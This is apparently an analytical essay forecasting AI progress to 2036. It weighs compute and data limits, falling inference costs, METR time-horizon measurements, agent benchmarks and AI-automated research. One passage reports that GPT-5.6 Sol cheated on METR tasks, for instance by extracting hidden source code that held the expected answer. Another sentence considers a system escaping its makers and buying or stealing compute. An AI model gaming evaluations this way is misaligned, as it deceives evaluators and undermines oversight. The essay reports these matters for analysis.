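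Together, the two factors amount to a 44-fold saving over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. This is well below sixfold, but the experiment left out reinforcement learning and companies' private methods. Its largest training runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26. Patel and Han also suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from both good and poor text.

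Still, their result suggests a better version of Rudi C's argument. Even if companies don't run out of text, they may run out of ways to improve their selection of it, because a fixed collection can be filtered only so well. Progress in pretraining would then slow long before anyone had used 300 trillion tokens.

### How far computing power can grow

Genewein and colleagues attribute the growth in effective compute to three factors. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms make it about three times as effective. Together, these factors increase effective compute a little over elevenfold a year, which they round down to tenfold. They think this pace could last without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, when effective compute would be about 1,000 times what it is now. But they consider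 it just as possible that AI will reach the limits of present methods by then.

Growth in spending is the hardest part to sustain. If spending grew 2.5-fold a year, a company that spent $50 billion on hardware in 2026 would spend about $2 trillion in 2030 and $12 trillion in 2032. No company could borrow such sums for long, so its income from AI would have to grow almost as fast. Spending growth will therefore almost certainly slow before December 2036, though a slowdown before 2030 is much less certain.

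Physical shortages could slow growth sooner. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that American electricity grids were struggling to supply data centres, and that new transmission lines often take many years to build. Chip factories also take years to build. The memory shortage of 2026 matters because AI processors need large amounts of fast memory to hold a model's parameters. Without enough of it, companies can't build as many machines or run models as large on each machine.

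These shortages are more likely to delay growth than to end it, because high prices give manufacturers a reason to expand. If investment collapsed, however, companies would stop ordering new machines, and suppliers would stop building the factories and power lines needed for later growth.

Progress depends less on ever larger training runs than it used to. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks that a developer could stay at the frontier with runs below 10^26 operations, because AI is making research more productive. But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If the total supply of compute stopped growing, algorithms would probably improve more slowly too.

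### What a slowdown would do to later gaps

Suppose that the ECI rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. This is a simplification, but it fits the record, since the index has risen in a roughly straight line while compute grew exponentially. If spending stopped growing but hardware and algorithms continued to improve, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of about elevenfold. Each year's gain in the index would then be 62% of what it is now. If spending stopped growing and algorithms improved only twofold a year, the gain would be 45% of what it is now.

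The table shows how many times models would improve by as much as they did from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 between December 2026 and December 2036. The middle column starts from the 14 points a year that reasoning models have gained. The last column starts from the 6 points a year that earlier models gained, in case the faster pace was a temporary effect of reinforcement learning.

| Growth in effective compute | Gaps, starting from 14 points a year | Gaps, starting from 6 points a year |
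|---|---|---|
| Present growth continues | 10.6 | 4.5 |
| Spending stops growing at the end of 2030 | 8.2 | 3.5 |
| Spending stops growing now | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| Spending stops growing now and algorithms improve twofold a year | 4.8 | 2.1 |

At Rudi C's predicted pace, there would be two and a half gaps in the same ten years. A sceptic can get a figure that low only by assuming that spending will stop growing almost immediately and that the faster progress since 2024 was temporary. Either could happen, but neither has yet. A slowdown from 2030 would remove only about a quarter of the expected progress.

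These gaps would add to what models can already do, so a shortage of data or computing power can make the next ten years safe only if the dangerous level is still several gaps above the models of December 2026.

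## Whether capable models stay slow and expensive to run

Rudi C called GPT-4 slow and expensive, but a model can be one without the other. The price of a fixed level of ability, such as GPT-4's, has fallen very quickly since 2023, while the price of using the best model on the market has often risen because the leading models now do far more computing per answer. The time one copy takes to answer matters less when thousands of copies can work together.

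### Where the cost comes from

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token takes about two arithmetic operations for every parameter in use. A model that used all of its 671 billion parameters would need about 1.3 trillion operations per token. Mixture-of-experts designs avoid most of these operations by using only some of the parameters for each token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) gives the example of a DeepSeek model of that size that uses only 37 billion parameters per token, which reduces the number of operations 18-fold.

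At its launch in March 2023, GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. OpenAI priced GPT-5.5 at $5 and $30. Input is cheaper than output because the computer can process a whole question at once, but has to generate the answer one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it.

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, which companies bill as output. The table shows the price of a 6,000-token question with a 1,000-token answer. The last column adds an illustrative 10,000 tokens of reasoning. For GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model from mid-2026, the table uses the reduced price that the newsletter Latent Space reported.

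| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Immediate answer | Answer after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $30 / $60 | 24 cents | not a reasoning model |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 / $30 | 6 cents | 36 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | 0.24 cents | 1.4 cents |

GPT-5.5 costs a quarter as much as GPT-4 if it answers immediately, but 50% more than GPT-4 if it reasons first. Luna is far cheaper than GPT-4 whether or not it reasons first. According to Latent Space, Luna matches GPT-5.4, OpenAI's main model in March 2026, on a general index of ability and costs about one-thirteenth as much per token.

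### How fast a given ability gets cheaper

Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that this cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

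Prices in that example fell much faster than average. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) estimates that prices have fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the questions would have become about 47 times cheaper in 18 months, but they became 725 times cheaper. Prices fell faster for mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than for games (7- to 10-fold). They fall fastest, by 66% a quarter, just after a model first reaches a given score, and about half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

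Other researchers have found slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a given score became 5 to 10 times cheaper each year between April 2024 and November 2025. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that the price per token at a fixed level of ability fell by only about 40% a year, and did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhu analysed list prices across the whole market, whereas Epoch followed the cheapest model that was good enough. Zhu's rate describes the market better, but Epoch's is more relevant to misuse, since an attacker needs only one cheap model that can do the job.

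One reader of Epoch's article objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors are paying for part of the price decline, and prices could rise again when the money runs out. Gundlach and colleagues provide a partial check with data on models whose weights are public. Anyone can run these models, so sellers have less freedom to set prices. Among the best-value ones, the cost of a given score still fell about 4.6-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute roughly a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms alone, and a financial crisis would not undo those improvements.

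Cost is no longer much of an obstacle for work at GPT-4's level. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) tested 24 models on 690 office tasks, such as sending emails, and found that the Chinese model Qwen3.5 did better than GPT-4 at about a hundredth of the cost.

### What the best models cost

*GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reports that GPT-5.5 cost about twice as much per token as GPT-5.4. The Pro version cost $30 per million input tokens and $180 per million output tokens, three times GPT-4's output price. But GPT-5.5 needed fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 for the same programming tasks. It also scored 85.0% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $1.87 per task, while the previous leader, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, had scored 84.6% at $13.62 per task.

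Over a longer period, the cost of setting records has risen. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the highest-scoring model on a benchmark became between 3 and 18 times more expensive each year. This can happen even while the price per token falls. If tokens become 10 times cheaper but the next record takes 100 times as many, it costs 10 times as much as the last one.

Part of the measured gap between generations therefore reflects higher spending. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast. This supports Rudi C, although scores on mathematics and programming tests improved only about a tenth more slowly. A higher price also doesn't guarantee a better result. In *Frontier3DBench* (2026), which tests models on building three-dimensional scenes, OpenAI's Sol scored 66 at about $1 a task and Anthropic's Opus scored 62 at about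 $21.

It is less clear whether agents are becoming more expensive for the work they do. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that METR's graphs of the growing length of tasks agents can complete leave out what those tasks cost. If task length and cost per task both triple each year, an agent's cost relative to a person's stays the same, but if cost per task rises tenfold, that relative cost more than triples each year. Ord found moderate evidence that the cost of having an agent do an hour's worth of human work was rising exponentially.

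A later analysis of METR's data, posted on LessWrong, came to the opposite conclusion. It compared each model's cost with a person's pay for the same task and found that the ratio did not increase from one leading model to the next. Even excluding runs that cost more than 1/32 of the human price, the length of tasks models could complete still doubled about every three months. This is a fairly direct test, because a trend that depended on high spending should have slowed under that limit. Zhu's estimates of the cost per completed task across the market were too uncertain to show whether that cost rose or fell. The token counts for each model came from a single measurement in summer 2026, so the data could not show whether token use changed.

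Comparing agents' costs with human pay can make agents look cheaper than they are if the comparison ignores failures. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), people charged an average of $24.79 a task, while an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 cost $2.39. If checking the work were free, an employer could let the agent retry until it succeeded and still save money at any success rate above 10%. If checking each attempt cost a quarter of the human price, about $6.20, the success rate would have to exceed 35%. Falling token prices do little to reduce the cost of checking, which is one reason an employer may see less benefit from cheap AI than Epoch's figures suggest.

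### How long one answer takes

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 took as long per token as GPT-5.4, even though larger, more capable models are often slower. Customers could also pay for more speed, but tokens 1.5 times as fast cost 2.5 times as much.

A better model can also finish sooner by taking fewer steps. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li et al., 2026) gave agents up to three hours for each of 77 long computer tasks. On tasks that required reproducing an existing program's behaviour, GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took a median of 37 steps and 26 minutes, compared with 67 steps and 36 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Tencent's hy4 also needed few steps, but each one took 141 seconds, so its median time to solve a task was two hours.

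Faster models would speed up this work only to a point. Depending on the model, the agents spent 48% to 76% of each run waiting for the model to respond, and the rest running programs and other tools. Even a model that responded instantly would shorten these runs only by a factor of about two to four.

Agents are nevertheless already much faster than people at work they can do. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* found that agents took 88% less time on tasks that both agents and people completed. Rudi C complained in 2023 that language models were hardly faster than a person, but for such tasks this was no longer true by 2025.

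### Many copies at once

In September 2026, OpenAI used thousands of copies of an unreleased model to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, with some trying to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others trying to disprove it. The agents could exchange messages within their group, run programs and read a stored copy of the internet.

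About 100 agents first solved a related problem, for a fluid without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems and gave them that solution. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used its programming tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. The group that found the answer had about 10,000 agents running at once. It produced the proof 88 hours after the effort began. Converting the proof into a form that a computer could check took another 17 hours.

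The 10,000 agents wrote around 130 billion tokens on the problem. If all of them had run for the full 88 hours, each would have averaged only about 40 tokens per second. A single agent at that speed would have needed about 100 years to write as much, though it might have avoided a good deal of duplicated work.

The expense was large for a person but small for a company. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens written across all the problems OpenAI attempted would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At the same price, the tokens written for the Navier–Stokes problem would have cost $6.5 million.

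How much time extra copies save depends on how much of the work they can divide. Computer scientists use a formula known as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here p is the share of the work that copies can do in parallel, and n is the number of copies. If copies can do 99% of a task in parallel, 10,000 of them finish it about 99 times as fast as one. If they can do only 90% in parallel, they finish it about 10 times as fast, and another million copies would hardly help.

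A search is easy to divide among many copies of a model. If one copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a proof, 10,000 copies working independently are almost certain to find it. But copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots, so their attempts are not really independent, which is a good reason to push them towards different approaches. There must also be a way to recognise a correct answer among thousands of wrong ones. Mathematics suits this method because a computer can check proofs, and so does the search for security flaws, because an attacker can test whether a break-in works.

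Other work has to be done in sequence. A programmer may discover the second fault in a system only after repairing the first, and researchers cannot learn from a long experiment until it ends. Running more copies of a model does not make cells grow or strangers trust it any faster. The speed of a single copy still matters for such tasks, but how long they take often depends on processes outside the computer.

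The supply of computing power limits how many copies of a model can run at once, but that supply is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Stewart (2026), in the 8 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports Epoch's upper bound of nearly 2 billion on the number of agents that could soon exist if they all ran on cheap models. Far fewer copies of the strongest models could run at once.

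### Who can afford it first

Suppose that a dangerous ability costs as much on arrival as the Navier–Stokes proof. A government or a large company could pay for it immediately, while an attacker with $10,000 would have to wait. If P is the starting price, B the attacker's budget and f the factor by which the price falls each year, the wait in years is

t = ln(P/B) / ln(f)

At Epoch's 13-fold rate, the attacker waits two and a half years. The slowdown Roodman and Bye found makes little difference, because the price falls faster than average at first. At a fivefold rate, the lower end of Gundlach and colleagues' range, the wait is four years. The wait is longer than a decade only at Zhu's rate, where it is about 13 years.

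The wait may be even shorter for abilities that don't require a large model. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that can run on a home computer's graphics card were at most about a year behind the frontier on several general benchmarks. A small model that matches a large one on exam questions may still be worse at long tasks, so the one-year figure probably understates the delay for the most demanding attacks.

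Cost gives much less protection against AI that automates AI research, because the first users would be the companies that already own the computers. Cost is a greater obstacle to a system that escapes its makers, because the system would have to buy or steal enough computing power to keep running.

Cost could delay a dangerous ability for everyone only if progress depended on spending that nobody could keep increasing. The spending behind new records has to level off. A task that costs $1,000 today would cost $59 million in ten years if the price tripled annually, and if the price rose 18-fold each year, it would exceed the world's annual output by the ninth year. But when Gundlach and colleagues removed the effect of higher spending, scores still improved at half the unadjusted rate in science and about nine-tenths of it in mathematics and programming. A spending limit would therefore delay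 a dangerous ability that depended on broad scientific knowledge more than one that depended on writing code.

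## Whether models can carry out long tasks on their own

Rudi C was right that GPT-4 had little agency. It had a 50% chance of completing METR's software tasks that take a skilled person about four minutes. By November 2026, the best models had the same chance on tasks that take a person about a working week. But agents still fail at more than half of the freelance projects that researchers have given them, and they carry little of what they learn from one job to the next.

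### What models do with a long input

An agent that works for hours builds up a long record of commands, error messages and drafts, and it later has to find the relevant parts. Rudi C doubted that anyone would solve this problem within the decade and linked to *Lost in the Middle* as evidence.

For that study, Liu and colleagues took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. They gave each model a question with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that passage to different positions. Models did best when the passage came first or last and worst when it was in the middle. Moving the passage could lower GPT-3.5's accuracy by more than 20%. GPT-3.5 answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when given only the right passage and 56.1% when given no passages, and it did worse than 56.1% when the answer was in the middle of 20 or 30 passages.

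Liu and colleagues also asked models to look up a random identifier in a list of up to 300 pairs. Claude 1.3 did this almost perfectly, but the accuracy of a version of GPT-3.5 with a longer context window fell to 45.6% when the pair was in the worst positions. Putting the question both before and after the list raised that to 100%, but this hardly helped with the Wikipedia passages. On inputs that fitted into both versions of GPT-3.5, the longer window made almost no difference.

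Better training removed much of the problem. *Lost in the Middle* appeared in July 2023, and by the following spring *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) suggested that models neglect the middle of a text because their training seldom teaches them that it can matter. The researchers generated questions whose answers depended on one or more short segments of about 128 tokens, placed anywhere in a text of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. A small open model trained on these questions largely overcame the weakness. *HELMET* (2024) tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models still favoured the end of the input, but often handled facts in the middle better than those at the start. Questions that require several scattered passages remained harder, and *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) focused on those.

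Context windows also grew quickly. In February 2024, seven months after Rudi C's comment, Google announced a model that could take in a million tokens, over a hundred times as many as the GPT-4 that Liu and colleagues tested. Models took longer to use that much text well. In one test, a model must find a particular one of eight very similar items hidden in a million tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.6* (February 2026) reports that the model scored 76%, compared with 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released four months earlier.

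Agents can also work around the limit. When the window is nearly full, the software can have the model summarise the work so far, then continue from the summary alone. An agent can save notes in files and search them later. In the Navier–Stokes effort, each agent wrote about 13 million tokens on average, enough to fill a million-token window 13 times, so the agents probably depended heavily on summaries, notes and messages.

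A summary keeps what seemed important when the model wrote it, so it may lose details that become important only later. Notes preserve those details, but they help only if the agent looks for them when it needs them.

Neither method changes the model's parameters. After six months in a job, a programmer knows which tests give false alarms and which shortcuts cause trouble, and has become better at the work. An agent starts each job with the same abilities, plus any notes it can read. Notes can pass on facts and instructions, but they are a poor substitute for practice. A company can train its next model on records of past work, but it does so only occasionally, and this training does not give each agent the experience of its own job.

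Rudi C's prediction about context was therefore wrong about the weakness that *Lost in the Middle* measured. A broader version of the prediction, that models would not retain what they learn from their work, has held up so far.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation measures what agents can do. METR uses well over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to attempt most of them. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, an average that one very slow attempt does not distort much. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings, so it uses expert estimates.

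METR then connects a model to software that lets it run commands and use tools, and has it attempt each task six times. Finally, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. The curve can be written as

P(t) = σ(β(log₂ H − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, σ is the same S-shaped function that the ECI uses, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which that chance is 80%.

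The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 4 hours 49 minutes, and 80% of the time on tasks that take 27 minutes. On a logistic curve through these two points, each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third. The same curve implies that the model would complete a 40-hour task about 22% of the time, but would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. METR does not publish a task length for 99% reliability, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, so the seven-second figure only illustrates how much the result depends on the reliability required.

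A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run, since agents usually work much faster. METR doesn't count a set of unrelated problems as one long task, so a thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour problems.

A model can consistently succeed on some tasks at its 50% horizon and consistently fail on others of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again after a failure would therefore often produce another failure.

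### From four minutes to a working week

GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes and an 80% horizon of 37 seconds, according to Wikipedia's *METR*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) puts OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 in the table below comes from *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). For GPT-6 Astra, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information, a technology news site. METR has changed its set of tasks over the years, so small differences between these figures mean little.

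| Model | Released or measured | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

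GPT-5.5 is missing because METR had not published a measurement of it when it last updated its page, in May 2026. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown about 600-fold since GPT-4. Faisal reports that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a working year, about 2,000 hours, in mid-2028.

Reliability has improved more slowly. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew about 72-fold and the 80% horizon about 44-fold. Part of that difference may come from how METR fits the curve. When METR (2026) tried other reasonable fits, most gave recent models shorter 50% horizons, and often longer 80% ones.

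### Why the longest readings are unreliable

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that are hard for the model, because a model that can do nearly all of them leaves few failures from which to estimate its limit. The version of the task set that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, but only 31 took eight hours or more, and people had been timed on just five of those.

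The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. At the current pace, horizons take nearly ten months to grow from the bottom of that interval to the top. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on this task set are unreliable.

GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because it often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours when counting the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when discarding them, and more than 270 hours when counting them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. Finding a way around a test takes some initiative, so the cheating is poor evidence of low agency, but it doesn't show that the model could have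 done the work.

The human timings are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons after allowing for failed attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. If the timings are all wrong in the same direction by as much as individual people differ, the true horizons could be 2.3 times longer or shorter. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the pace of growth is better established than any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the pace too.

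Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Much of the progress from GPT-4 to o3 was through the easier range, so the early growth looks more impressive than it was. This doesn't apply to the growth from two hours to a week, which is outside that range.

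Companies may also train their models on the kinds of task that METR uses. *How to game the METR plot* points out that one important range of task lengths contained only 14 tasks. Most were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning problems, which AI companies have commercial reasons to work hard on. Solving one or two more of them would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. So a longer horizon may partly reflect training on these kinds of task, and other abilities may not have improved as much.

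In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's updated set of tasks, which are much longer and more open-ended, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new tasks make the week-long figure for GPT-6 Astra more credible than an extrapolation from the old ones would be. But their lengths are estimates, understandably, since timing several experts on a task that takes weeks would be very expensive.

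### Freelance projects and unfamiliar games

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests agents on 240 paid freelance projects in areas such as animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional about eleven and a half hours. Each agent received the client's instructions and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

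Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded at 41.3% of the projects at a high-effort setting. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored about 21%. Because people judged these projects, the increase is strong evidence that agency can improve even where a computer can't mark the answers, though the best agent still failed at most of the projects.

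GPT-6 Astra's two results suggest that a task's difficulty depends on more than its length. The model can complete week-long software tasks about half the time, but only a fifth of freelance projects, most of which take a person much less than a week. Many of those projects involve video, sound or 3D design, at which language models are weaker than at programming. METR has found that time horizons in other fields grow at similar rates but differ greatly in length, and it expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

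ARC-AGI-3 tests the ability to work out an unfamiliar task, which practice at familiar work cannot provide. Its small games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Progress was similar on the earlier puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, on which o3 scored 3% in May 2025 and which Astra has nearly solved.

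Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. The 30-point difference shows how much an agent's performance can depend on the software around the model. It is also a reason to be cautious about judging GPT-4 by its performance with software as crude as AutoGPT.

These results weaken the claim that language models can only apply templates from their training. But games are short and respond immediately to every move. A model that learns a game's rules in a few minutes shows that it can adapt within a session, but not whether it could keep improving at a job for months.

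### Why agents do worse at real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions, need no knowledge of earlier conversations, and end in a result that software can check. The people METR times are also new to each task, like a freelancer or a recent recruit. Someone who already knew the project would often finish sooner, so a model with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

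Benchmark scores can greatly overstate how often models produce usable code. SWE-bench tests models on real faults in public software projects, and a model passes if its repair satisfies the project's automated tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that maintainers of such projects rejected half of the changes that had passed, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. At that rate, a model that scores 70% would produce an acceptable repair only about 35% of the time.

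OpenAI has found a similar gap in its own work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and failed 75% of complex programming tasks related to running models. If these results are typical, the 50% horizon for OpenAI's own research tasks is no more than about four hours, roughly a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tests.

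Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, centres a sceptical argument on this. Naam compared horizons at 80% reliability on tasks inside OpenAI and Google with those predicted from the same models' ECI scores. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

If both horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would delay progress by only about a year and a half, and a 41-fold gap by slightly more. Naam's case for a much longer delay therefore depends on another finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the gap will keep widening and the forecasts based on METR's tests will be badly wrong. But four months is a short period, and employees may have started giving agents harder work as the agents improved.

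Models do worst at work that depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Matt Putz, one of METR's researchers, expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

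### Whether agents make programmers faster

Tests of agents working alone don't measure the benefit of having a person to correct them. METR measured that benefit in early 2025 by having sixteen experienced programmers work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly deciding whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, a result sceptics have cited, yet they believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

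The trial is good evidence that impressions of productivity can be wrong, but it is not good evidence about current models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer models speed programmers up materially. METR could no longer measure the size of the speedup because some programmers refused to take part, or left out certain tasks, when they expected AI to help a lot. The remaining tasks were therefore those on which AI was likely to help least, and METR thinks the true benefit was larger than its raw data suggested. Many programmers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any single task a poor measure of how much AI helps.

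The refusals show how much programmers had come to value AI, but the first trial showed that their opinion can't replace a measurement. METR is looking for other methods, such as analysing records of what programming agents do.

### How much of the 2023 claim still stands

Rudi C described GPT-4 correctly, since a model that fails half of all four-minute tasks cannot carry out a plan of any length. As a forecast about later models, the claim has already failed for well-specified work on a computer, where the best agents can now keep going for the equivalent of days. The exact measurements are uncertain, but even at the bottom of its interval, 8.5 hours, Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was more than a hundred times as long as GPT-4's, and more capable models have appeared since.

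The claim is still somewhat persuasive for long projects with vague goals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the company's agents can carry out well-defined research tasks of a few days, but that people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. An agent that cannot retain what it learns from its mistakes is also at a disadvantage in any plan that takes months, particularly against people who can learn how it behaves.

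This remaining weakness is little reason for confidence about the next ten years. On freelance projects, the best success rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in little more than a year. If agents' performance on messy work is only a year or two behind their performance on tidy tests, it will match today's test results well before December 2036. A sceptic would have to show that progress on messy work is levelling off, and Naam's four months of data from OpenAI are so far the best evidence of that.

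The weakness also matters less for misuse, because a person can split an attack on a computer network into well-specified pieces similar to the cybersecurity tasks in METR's tests.

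## Whether AI research done by AI widens the gaps

Rudi C's forecast assumes that people do the research that separates one generation from the next. If models do a large share of it, each generation helps build its successor, and the gaps could widen. By late 2026 there was fairly good evidence that AI had sped up research at one company, Anthropic. There is much less evidence on whether such a speed-up can sustain itself.

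### A simple model of the loop

Better models do more research, and the research produces better models. Economists who study innovation describe loops of this kind with an equation for how fast a technology improves:

growth rate of S = a × L^λ × S^(−β)

Here S is the efficiency of AI software, meaning the ability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. L is research labour, and a is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve the software twice as fast. If it is lower, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With the same number of researchers, each doubling of S divides its growth rate by 2^β.

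While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does nearly all of it, L grows in proportion to S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λ − β), so progress accelerates if λ/β is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

Suppose λ is 1. If β is 0.8, each doubling of S takes about 0.87 times as long as the last, and if β is 1.25, it takes about 1.19 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take just under six years when β is 0.8 and almost 25 years when it is 1.25, compared with ten years at a steady pace.

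Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, assumes that software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the computing power available for research (Tadepalli, 2026, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*). On that assumption, doubling the labour alone makes progress only 46% faster. If the supply of chips is fixed, λ is in effect 0.55, and even with β at 0.8 each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last. So someone can expect AI to replace every human researcher without expecting runaway progress.

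### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look so far at whether AI is speeding up research at a leading company. The assessment took eleven weeks, from August to October, and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR saw the scores of unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models.

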